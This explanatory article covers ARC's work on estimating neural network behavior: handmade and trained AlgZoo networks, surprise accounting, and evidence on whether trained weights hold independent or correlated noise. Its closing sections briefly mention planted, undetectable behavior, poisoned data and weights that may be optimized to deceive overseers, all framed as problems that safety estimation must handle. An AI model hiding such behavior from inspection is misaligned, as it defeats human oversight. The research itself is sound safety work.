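ARC chose the weights of the handmade versions after studying the trained networks. The last handmade version needs 22 hidden units instead of 16.

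### Two numbers and ten weights

With two numbers, the second largest is the smaller one. In ARC's handmade version, u is (+1, −1), and W has the rows (−1, +1) and (+1, −1). The first position's score is the first unit minus the second, and the second position's score is the reverse.

Suppose the numbers are 2 and then 5. After the first step, the units hold ReLU(2) = 2 and ReLU(−2) = 0. After the second, they hold ReLU(−2 + 5) = 3 and ReLU(2 − 5) = 0. The scores are 3 and −3, so the network correctly picks the first position. If the first number is negative, the second unit stores its absolute value. In both cases, for inputs x and then y, the units end up holding ReLU(y − x) and ReLU(x − y), and the answer is always right.

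The trained network approximates this design. Rescaling its units, which doesn't change its outputs, makes u exactly (+1, −1). The rows of W are then (−p, q) and (r, −s), where p and s are between 0 and 1, and q and r are at least 1. The first unit lowers the second position's lead over the first position by an amount A, and the second unit raises it by an amount B, where A and B are positive. This lead should be positive exactly when y is smaller than x.

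If x is positive, there are three cases:

1. If y is above rx, only the first unit is on. The lead is −A(y − px), which is negative, as it should be.
2. If y is below px, only the second unit is on. The lead is B(rx − y), which is positive, as it should be.
3. If y lies between px and rx, both units are on. The lead is (Ap + Br)x − (A + B)y.

Only the third case can give a wrong answer, and it does so only because Ap + Br and A + B differ in the trained network, by about one part in 2,048. The answer therefore switches at a line slightly off y = x, and the network is wrong between the two lines. Negative values of x give three similar cases.

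Since the inputs are independent normal numbers, the point (x, y) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The error rate is therefore the share of directions that fall between the two lines. Near y = x, a slope difference of 1/2,048 is an angle of about 1/4,096 radians. There is one such wedge for positive x and one for negative x, so the error rate is

2 × (1/4,096) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000.

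ARC reports that the measured rate is very close to this. The estimate takes a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

ARC counts about 40 bits of surprise in this explanation. The signs of the ten weights and the sizes of the four recurrent weights relative to 1 take 14 bits. Comparing the coefficients of x and y in the four cases with only one unit on takes 4 more. The near-equality of the coefficients takes 11 bits in each of the other two cases. The 4 bits for the comparisons look redundant, since the comparisons follow from the sizes of p, q, r and s, so 36 bits may be enough. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of selection, because training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal.

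These six cases cover every input, so the explanation can also serve as a proof, apart from rounding errors. Like the behavior of the small logic circuit that always outputs TRUE, this network's behavior has both a good explanation and a short proof.

### Three numbers and 32 weights

A network with four units and three inputs already has too many cases for ARC to accept a list of them as an explanation. ARC instead uses approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce both the computation and the surprise. It made two estimates, which use different symmetries and take different amounts of computation.

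An estimate can be close to one network's accuracy by luck, so ARC adds random noise to the weights many times and averages the estimate's squared error over the altered networks. Its method does roughly as well as sampling on this test. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure than it is about the smaller one. An estimate can treat an approximate symmetry as exact without bounding the difference, as a proof would have to.

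### Ten numbers and 432 weights

In the largest of the three networks, each input produces 160 on/off states, one for each of 16 units at each of ten steps. The number of combinations that can occur grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, so listing them takes far too long. The list would also fail surprise accounting. The network's 432 weights take up about 13,800 bits at 32 bits each, and training can't have applied more selection than that, while a separate check for every combination would carry far more surprise.

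ARC instead looked for units with recognizable functions. Neurons 2 and 4 are nearly isolated from the rest. If they hold a and b when x arrives, they change to approximately ReLU(a + b) and ReLU(x − a − b). With the inputs 3, 1 and 5, this gives:

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The sum is the largest number so far, or zero if all have been negative. Neuron 2 holds the maximum from one step earlier, and neuron 4 holds the latest increase.

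Three other neurons build on these two. Neuron 7 holds the maximum so far minus the latest number. Neuron 6 does the same but leaves the next-to-latest number out of the maximum, and neuron 1 leaves out the number before that. These "leave-one-out" maximums are useful because omitting a number changes the maximum only if that number is the largest, in which case it drops to the second largest. The handmade version computes all ten of them.

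The analysis stops after these five neurons. Most of the other 11 have many strong connections, and ARC hasn't matched most of the trained neurons to those in its handmade version. It also treated weights close to 0 or 1 as exactly 0 or 1 and hasn't accounted for the resulting errors, which matter more for more complex neurons.

A prover would face the same error terms here, but the presumption of independence is harder to justify than in a wide network. With only 16 units, few terms can cancel. The network also applies the same weights at all ten steps, so an error in one weight recurs each time. Because of this weight sharing, the Alignment Research Center expects even random recurrent networks to be much harder to estimate than the random networks it has handled.

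ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. One run of the network takes about 2,900 multiplications, so an estimate from 1,000 runs takes about 2.9 million and has a typical error of 0.7 percentage points. For most of the larger AlgZoo networks, ARC would consider matching sampling "a major research breakthrough".

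### Readers' attempts

Two readers attempted the challenge in the online discussion of ARC's post. The first studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 and found that the recurrent input to each is close to a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. This formula accounts for 99.2% of the variation, though only about 95% in some subsets. But the reader fitted the formula to the network's observed behavior and could only partly explain how the network's weights produce it.

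The second reader, Martin Keane, found that disabling almost any neuron severely reduces accuracy. As the network reads a sequence, its hidden values follow a spiral, and the output layer converts the angle along the spiral into a position. A correction about a quarter as large separates the second-largest number from the largest.

Someone in the discussion asked Keane to turn this into a mechanistic estimate by deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. He then worked out which ReLUs are on at each step for each pair of positions that the two largest numbers can occupy. With that pattern fixed, the network is linear, and all the later steps combine into one matrix. The scores depend on very few directions in the hidden values. When the largest number comes first, three directions account for 94–98% of the variation in the scores.

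This is progress on the mechanism, but his formula for the final state uses only the two largest numbers. Keane had found that replacing the other eight with zeros raises the network's accuracy to 100%. The eight smaller numbers therefore cause the mistakes, and an accuracy estimate that ignores them would be 100%. That is 4.7 percentage points too high, about the typical error of sampling with just 20 runs.

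### Networks with one trained layer

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also tried to extend its theory from random networks to trained ones. *Competing with sampling* considers a network with a single, very wide hidden layer. The first layer's weights stay random, and gradient descent adjusts only the second layer's, so training changes only how the network combines its hidden units.

Even this much training can make cumulant propagation fail, because a trained second layer can combine the units so that the largest cumulants are the high-order ones, which the method drops. ARC wants an estimator that works for every choice of second-layer weights, with the error averaged over the random first layer.

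Its approach is to approximate the sum that enters the output unit by a polynomial in the inputs, and calculate the polynomial's cumulants from its coefficients. For example, if the polynomial is Σ Aᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ with a symmetric table A and standard normal inputs, its third cumulant is

8 Σ AᵢⱼAⱼₖAₖᵢ,

which joins three copies of the table in a ring. Polynomials of higher degree have larger tables that can join in many more ways, and the full calculation is an infinite sum.

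ARC solves half of the problem by supplying the tables as advice. They fit into the space allowed for an explanation as long as the hidden layer has more units than the estimator has samples to match. ARC believes it could also learn the tables during training. The other half of the problem is approximating the sum. Brute force works if the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input. For smaller but still large layers, ARC needs a way to recognize which terms are negligible. In 2025 it had made substantial progress on this but had no complete solution. The algorithm might also be too complex to beat sampling in practice.

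As of late September 2026, ARC's posts include no finished solution to this problem and no later result on AlgZoo. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) identifies the same difficulty for trained networks in general. The estimator would need advice on which high-order relations to track, and that advice would need updating at every training step. ARC hasn't yet found a procedure for this.

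### What a missing explanation can mean

The 432-weight network is a difficult case for the claim that networks can have explanations without having short proofs, because no one has found an adequate explanation of it either. Such an explanation may not exist, or people may not have searched well enough.

Under surprise accounting, an explanation is adequate if its total surprise is no more than the amount of selection. A larger total suggests that the explanation is missing some structure, but it doesn't prove that the structure exists or that anyone could find it. Proving that there is no better explanation would require ruling out every alternative. For descriptions of data in general, Gregory Chaitin proved that a fixed formal system can't show that any particular string needs a description longer than some fixed limit. Failed searches are therefore weak evidence that no explanation exists,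 just as they are for short proofs. ARC also hasn't measured how much selection produced the 432-weight network, so the target for total surprise is uncertain.

Length alone is also the wrong test. Random weights can't be compressed, but the fact that they are random may be enough to explain them. Mike Winer of ARC therefore suggests measuring "sophistication", the number of bits needed to describe an object's structure, excluding the bits that look random.

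Researchers could test a method of searching for explanations on networks with a known mechanism, such as ARC's handmade ones with noise added to their weights. If the method reliably recovered the mechanism there but found nothing in trained networks of the same size, this would be some evidence that the trained networks lack a comparable explanation. So far, people have studied the 432-weight network mostly by hand, which is a weak search.

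In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director separates two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which the director considers very likely. The second is that explaining a phenomenon isn't much harder than finding it. The director gives this less than even odds, and puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. The evidence from AlgZoo counts mostly against the second bet. The case for the first rests largely on mathematics and physics, where people have eventually explained nearly every surprising result of this kind.

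### Explanations as large as the network

ARC doesn't expect people to be able to read the explanations it wants. According to *Competing with sampling*, an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. An algorithm would read it and produce the estimate. ARC allows this size for two reasons. It wants to learn the explanation alongside the weights, so updating one should take about as long as updating the other. It also thinks it would be an outrageous coincidence for an object to have much more independent structure than its size.

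By this standard, a reader's failure to understand 11 neurons is weak evidence that they have no explanation. A suitable explanation might consist of a few hundred numbers that no one can interpret. The AlgZoo analysis also started from the finished weights, without a record of the training or selection that produced them. Wu and colleagues conjecture that a mechanistic method can match any other estimation procedure if such a record is available.

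This allowance makes the claim harder to refute by looking at networks, but someone can still test it by comparing an estimator's error with that of sampling, whether or not the explanation is readable. However, the word "explanation" then loses much of its ordinary meaning. An explanation that nobody can read doesn't help people understand the network, and that help was one of the advantages explanations were supposed to share with short proofs.

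ARC would also let an explanation include claims that the estimator can't check. Suppose training tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by chance. An observer of the selection can report it, but can't give a short demonstration that the chosen network is unusual. The estimator has to accept the report without checking it, which a proof verifier never does.

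Such explanations might be compressed descriptions of a network's weights. ARC suggested first finding an estimator that works without advice on any network whose weights can't be compressed into a much shorter description that unpacks quickly. For other networks, the explanation would be that shorter description, and the estimator would use it instead of the original weights. ARC hoped that any structure that could mislead the estimator would also make the weights compressible. By May 2026, it no longer thought this would work quite as stated, because a network could start by computing a scrambled function of its own weights, and the structure that matters might then appear only in the scrambled result.

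## Does gradient training leave random noise or correlated noise?

An estimate that treats a trained network's leftover effects as independent is reliable only if that assumption holds. This assumption holds in wide random networks because a random number generator produced the weights. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce errors on training examples, could leave correlations that nobody has pointed out, and even very weak ones would make the estimate inaccurate.

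Take n terms that average zero and have typical size a, and let r be the average correlation between two different terms. Under independence, the n(n − 1) cross products in the variance of the sum average out to zero. Now each contributes ra² on average, so the variance is

na² × (1 + (n − 1)r).

For a million terms of size 0.001, this gives:

| Average correlation r | Typical size of the sum |
|---|---|
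| −0.000001 | 0.001 |
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.000001 | 1.4 |
| 0.001 | 32 |
| 1 | 1,000 |

A correlation of 0.001 is too weak to detect in any one pair without millions of observations, yet it makes the sum about 32 times larger than independence predicts. An average correlation of minus one in a million makes the sum almost vanish. You can detect either effect by running the network on typical inputs and measuring the sum, but not by estimating the sum under an assumption of independence.

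In a network, each term is a weight times an input, and the inputs to a layer are usually correlated. This does little harm if the signs of the weights are unrelated to those correlations, because the cross products then have random signs and largely cancel. But training fits the weights to the inputs, so the cross products may not cancel.

### How one gradient step aligns a million weights

Suppose a unit adds up a million inputs, each +1 or −1, using weights of typical size 0.001 with random signs. Its output has a standard deviation of 1. Now suppose we pick one pattern of inputs and shift each weight by 0.3% of its size, or 0.000003, upward where the pattern has +1 and downward where it has −1. Each shift raises the output on that pattern by 0.000003, so a million of them raise it by 3, which is three standard deviations.

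Nobody could find this shift by inspecting the weights. It changes the output on an unrelated pattern by only about 0.003. Even without the shift, about one pattern in 740 gives an output of 3 or more by chance, and nothing in the finished weights distinguishes the chosen pattern from those.

Gradient descent makes exactly this kind of shift. Let y = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ be the unit's output, and let g be the rate at which the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, rises with y. The loss then rises with wᵢ at the rate gxᵢ. A step with learning rate η therefore changes wᵢ by −ηgxᵢ, and the output changes by

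−ηg × (x₁² + … + xₙ²).

The squares are never negative, so these terms cannot cancel. In general, a sum of n independent terms with mean μ and standard deviation σ is about nμ plus a random part of size √n × σ (*Rethinking LoRA Initialization for Robust Asymmetric Learning Rates*, 2026). A gradient step gives the terms a common mean, and when n is large enough, nμ exceeds the random part even if μ is tiny.

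Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, measure this effect with a ratio they call alignment, which is the size of a layer's output divided by the product of the sizes of its input and its weights. With C inputs per unit, alignment is about 1/√C for random weights and 1 for a gradient step on a single example. Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, point out that the change to each weight must therefore be inversely proportional to the layer's width, or the outputs of wide networks would change too much at each step.

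Real training averages the steps for many examples, which dilutes the effect. In Kosson and colleagues' language-model experiments, each batch had 1,048,576 tokens, and no layer had more than 6,144 inputs. If the tokens were unrelated, the other tokens' combined random contribution to the change in any one token's output would be about 13 times as large as that token's own. Contributions add up across a batch when many examples share a pattern, so common patterns get a strong aligned push, which is how the network learns its main mechanism. A pattern that appears once gets only a weak push.

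Measurements leave the final degree of alignment uncertain. In *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024) noted that theorists had assumed strong alignment without measuring it much, and found many settings where the best learning rates contradicted that assumption. Kosson and colleagues found that the updates start out much more aligned than the weights, but that the ratio of their alignments soon falls to about 1, largely because the updates become less aligned. The drop therefore doesn't show that the weights become more aligned.

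Their experiments cast doubt on the idea that the leftovers are just the random numbers a network started with. Most large models use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a learning rate of 0.004 and a weight decay of 0.1, both used in the paper, 10,000 steps reduce the initial weights to less than 2% of their original size. The final weights then consist almost entirely of accumulated gradient steps, so any noise in them came from training.

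### Why the leftovers might cancel anyway

Other features of gradient descent limit harmful correlations. The step is zero when the unit's output doesn't affect the loss, so a leftover that has no effect on the loss gets no aligned push. The step also doesn't move the weights in directions that the training inputs never occupy. If a layer has 4,096 inputs but the training examples span only 1,000 dimensions, the weights keep their initial random values in the other 3,096, apart from weight decay. This is exact for plain gradient descent but only approximate for Adam, a common variant that rescales each weight's step separately.

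When a leftover causes errors, training tends to reduce it. Suppose the million small terms happen to total 1 on some training example and push the answer the wrong way. Shifting each weight by 0.1% of its size brings the total to zero. Training could do this for many examples at once. To make the terms total exactly zero on 10,000 unrelated patterns, it would have to change a typical weight by about 10%.

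The leftovers would then cancel far better than chance on those 10,000 patterns, but they would still total about 1 on a new, unrelated pattern. An estimate that assumes independence would overstate the total on familiar inputs and be about right on unfamiliar ones. Sampling only familiar inputs would make the network look safer than it is on unfamiliar ones.

These arguments point in opposite directions, and neither includes a number for a real network, so the question is empirical.

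### Spectra of trained weights

Physicists have a standard way to check whether a large table of numbers looks random. They compute its spectrum, the list of its singular values, which are the sizes of the rank-one pieces that make up the table. If the entries are independent and have typical size σ, nearly all the singular values of a table with m rows and n columns, where n is at least m, lie between

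σ(√n − √m) and σ(√n + √m).

This range, the Marchenko–Pastur band, runs from about 28σ to 83σ for a table of 768 by 3,072. Singular values outside the band are evidence of structure.

In a 2021 paper, Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney applied this method to image networks and found that the spectra of modern trained networks often have a long tail of large values instead of a clean band with a few exceptions. In 2022, Matthias Thamm, Max Staats and Bernd Rosenow argued that departures from the band indicate where a network has learned something, while a spectrum that stays within it suggests that the weights are close to their random starting values.

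The same three physicists also examined the individual entries of the rank-one pieces, in *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices* (2022). They used a statistical test whose p-value should average 0.5 for random pieces. Inside the band the p-values were higher, meaning that the entries matched the random pattern more closely than chance would predict. They reproduced the effect by adding a few structured pieces to a purely random table, which raised the average p-value to 0.71. The random pieces have to be perpendicular to the structured ones, which makes them look more regular than they would by chance.

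*Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) examines the language models BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B. The query matrices, which help determine where attention goes, have many singular values above the band expected from random noise. The singular values of the attention-output matrices, which process what attention collects, stay close to that band.

Staats and colleagues then compared the weights with the inputs, which bears on independence. For each layer, they found the main directions in which its inputs vary and measured how closely each rank-one piece of the weights lines up with one of them, on a scale from 0 to 1. In BERT's 768-dimensional space, the best match for an unrelated direction would be a little over 0.1. In one BERT matrix, pieces outside the band had matches above 0.5, while those inside it had much weaker matches. A Pythia attention-output matrix whose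 spectrum lay entirely inside the band had no notable matches.

This is fairly direct evidence that the random-looking parts of a trained weight matrix have little to do with the inputs. But the measurement compares directions one pair at a time, so it would miss a weak alignment spread over hundreds of directions. In the million-weight example, the alignment with the chosen pattern was only 0.003.

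The smallest singular values also carry information. In some of Pythia's feed-forward layers, they fall below the band, and deleting the smallest tenth harmed the model's predictions more than deleting a tenth from the middle of the list. These small pieces lined up with the inputs only late in training. Staats and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT on yes-or-no questions. Deleting the smallest tenth before fine-tuning hardly affected the final accuracy, but deleting it afterward reduced accuracy sharply. Keeping only the largest pieces as the main mechanism and dismissing the rest as noise would therefore have discarded much of what the model learned during fine-tuning.

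Pieces that look random can matter as well. Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, deleted 139,423 randomly chosen pieces below the band's upper edge from the attention layers of LLaMA-1-7B. The model's score fell by 0.7 percentage points on HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference, but by 6 points on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge. In LLaMA-3-8B, they deleted 7,013 such pieces from the value matrices, about a fifth of all the pieces in those matrices, and the MMLU score fell from 66% to 25%, the level expected from guessing. Two of the paper's tables give different counts of the unusually large weights in these models, so its figures need independent confirmation.

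### What a random-looking spectrum leaves open

Even a perfect fit to the band would not show that the noise is independent of the inputs, because singular values contain no information about the inputs. Suppose a random 4,096 by 4,096 table has entries of typical size 1/64, which gives a band from 0 to 2. If we rotate the table's input side so that the direction it stretches most lines up with a common training input, scaled to length 1, every singular value stays the same. But the table's output along the corresponding output direction is now 2 for that input, compared with about 1/32 for an unrelated input of the same length.

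Structure can also be hidden inside the band. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a planted piece produces an outlier only if it is stronger than a threshold. The threshold in this table is 1, so a piece of size 0.9 would produce no outlier. Yet on the input it responds to, its effect in its own output direction would be 58 times that of the random background.

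Two random-looking tables may also be related to each other. For example, a table has the same singular values as its transpose, which is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. If we multiply our random table by an unrelated one, the entries of the product have a typical size of 1/64, but if we multiply it by its transpose, each diagonal entry is about 1. We can't distinguish these cases by looking at each table's singular values separately.

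Relations between layers occur in practice. Staats and colleagues trained a small image classifier whose first two layers stayed frozen at their initial random values, so those weights were independent of the data. When they deleted rank-one pieces making up 80% of the total size in the frozen layers, accuracy fell from 46% to chance. The same deletion in a network with all layers trained lowered accuracy only from 53.5% to about 50%. The later layers of the first network had learned to depend on fine details of the random ones.

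Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, found a related effect in 100 networks they trained to read handwritten digits. In many cases, they could reset a middle layer to its initial random values with little loss of accuracy. Using new random values from the same distribution often reduced accuracy severely. The two sets of values have the same kind of spectrum, so the spectrum can't explain the difference. The rest of the network had probably adapted to the initial values during training.

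They mainly challenged a statistic that Martin and Mahoney had proposed for identifying well-trained layers from the spectrum alone. It failed to predict which layers would tolerate replacement, and it classified some untrained layers as well trained.

Theorems about pruning, the removal of unneeded weights, don't show whether training leaves random or correlated noise either. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via a Combination of the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution* (2025) proves that deleting the random part of a weight matrix barely changes a network's outputs, but it assumes this part is random. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko--Pastur Distribution* (2026) divides trained weights into signal and noise in the same way and calls the division a modeling device, not a claim about real networks.

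### Inputs that make small effects add up

Independence also fails when someone chooses the inputs after looking at the weights. Suppose a unit reads the 150,528 values of a photograph, using weights of size 1/388 with random signs. Changing each value by 2/255, up or down at random, moves the output by about 0.008. If each change instead has the same sign as its weight, the small effects all add up, and the output moves by about 3.

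In 2014, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy gave this explanation for adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that fool a network. In their best-known example, a change too small to see made a classifier label a photo of a panda as a gibbon with 99% confidence.

Adversarial examples prove that many small terms can line up, but not that training lined them up. Networks with purely random weights have them too, because an attacker can read the weights and choose an input that correlates with them. But a change tailored to the random noise in one network's weights should have no special effect on a network with different noise, yet adversarial examples often fool separately trained networks. Much of what the attacks exploit must therefore come from something the networks share, most likely patterns in the training data.

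Andrew Ilyas and colleagues supported this explanation with an experiment in 2019. They altered images so that a classifier mistook each one for a different class, relabeled each image with that class, and trained a new network only on these images. The new network classified unaltered images far better than chance. The barely visible changes must therefore have included patterns that also occur in ordinary images of those classes. Someone searching for a network's main mechanism could easily mistake its response to such patterns for noise.

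An estimate that assumes independent noise applies at best to inputs chosen without using the weights. Cryptographic results also imply that someone who controls training could plant behavior that no efficient algorithm could find by examining the finished weights.

### Replacing the leftovers with fresh noise

A more decisive test would keep the part of a network that someone can explain, replace the leftovers with random noise many times, and compare the original network with the noisy versions. Each noise matrix should have the same singular values as the leftover matrix it replaces, but randomly rotated directions. If the original behaves like a typical noisy version, its leftovers act like independent noise on the inputs tested. If it makes more errors than nearly all the noisy versions, the leftovers have harmful correlations. If it makes fewer errors than nearly all of them, the leftovers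 either cancel better than chance or do something useful.

Many studies delete the leftovers, which shows whether they matter but not whether they are correlated. Even independent random weights can matter, as the frozen layers did. The test should also include inputs selected to make the leftovers add up, because ordinary inputs might show no difference.

In the transformer that picks the largest of four numbers, the leftover attention noise at its worst was almost twice as large as expected if its entries were independent. Randomly flipping the signs of those entries would show whether correlations cause the excess, and would take little compute.

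Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023) came close to this test on larger networks in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*. They used image classifiers in which fixed filters process the spatial patterns and training adjusts only how the resulting channels combine. They recorded the covariance of each layer's weights, which describes the directions in which those weights vary most. Then they drew new weights at random with the same covariances, rotating each layer to match the one before it. On CIFAR-10, the trained network classified 92% of images correctly and the resampled network 85%, or 89% after they retrained its final classifier.

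Most of what the covariances left out therefore behaved like independent noise, though the error rate nearly doubled without retraining. But the favored directions align with the inputs, so the experiment preserved correlations that a random rotation would have destroyed. The good results also required wide layers, and Guth and colleagues consider the model too restrictive for trained networks in general.

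*Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (Shihab, Akhter and colleagues, 2026) also used randomly rotated pieces as a control. Shihab and colleagues deleted the largest 1% of rank-one pieces from selected layers of four language models. In Llama-3.1-8B, deleting them from the query and key matrices lowered the score on grade-school math problems by 25.1 points, while matched random edits lowered it by 2.6 points. The directions of the largest pieces clearly matter, but the experiment doesn't establish the same for the small pieces, where most of the supposed noise would be.

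*The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (2020) reports that networks near the start of training tolerated a good deal of random noise in their weights. But certain specific changes impaired later learning more than their small overall size would suggest. Even this early in training, the arrangement of small differences between weights seems to matter.

### Recording structure while it forms

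In the example of the million weights, the finished weights revealed nothing about the chosen pattern. But someone who knows the pattern can measure the weights' alignment with it by multiplying each weight by its input and adding the products. The pattern is visible during training, because each step changes the weights by a multiple of the current inputs. This is a reason to record correlations as they arise instead of searching for them afterward.

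ARC proposes to build its whole approach on such a record. The observer who watches training would pass the resulting advice to an estimator, which would estimate how often the network would behave catastrophically. Developers would then train the network to lower that estimate. If this worked, they could train against a failure that had never appeared in any test.

The method depends on dividing the network into parts that, in ARC's words, "can't conspire against you". Examining neurons one at a time wouldn't be enough, because a harmful plan would lie in how they interact. Each part has to be simple, and the parts have to be independent once the estimator has taken the advice into account. The presumption of independence would then apply only to what the known correlations leave unexplained.

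ARC would still allow the estimator to learn about the world by sampling. Nobody can deduce from a network's weights how often people ask for homework help, so someone has to measure it. ARC considers such sampling safe, except when someone has deliberately poisoned the data, because training optimizes the weights to look good to us and possibly to deceive us, while nothing has optimized nature in that way. ARC loosely accepts the description of its plan as training a second model that is honest by design.

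ARC wants advice about as long as the list of weights, so the observer would have to summarize rather than keep a complete record. One of Kosson and colleagues' language models has a billion weights and trained on 20 billion tokens. Storing the inputs to just one layer, with 2,048 values per token, would take about 41 trillion numbers, or 41,000 per weight.

One possible summary is the covariance of each layer's inputs. For a layer with 2,048 inputs, the covariance has about 4 million entries, as many as a square weight matrix of that width. Guth and colleagues found that the directions their trained weights favored were close to the main directions in the inputs, so in networks like theirs the covariance would capture much of what training did. But it averages over all examples, so it would barely reflect patterns that occurred only a few times, and these could cause the rare failures that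 ARC most wants to predict.
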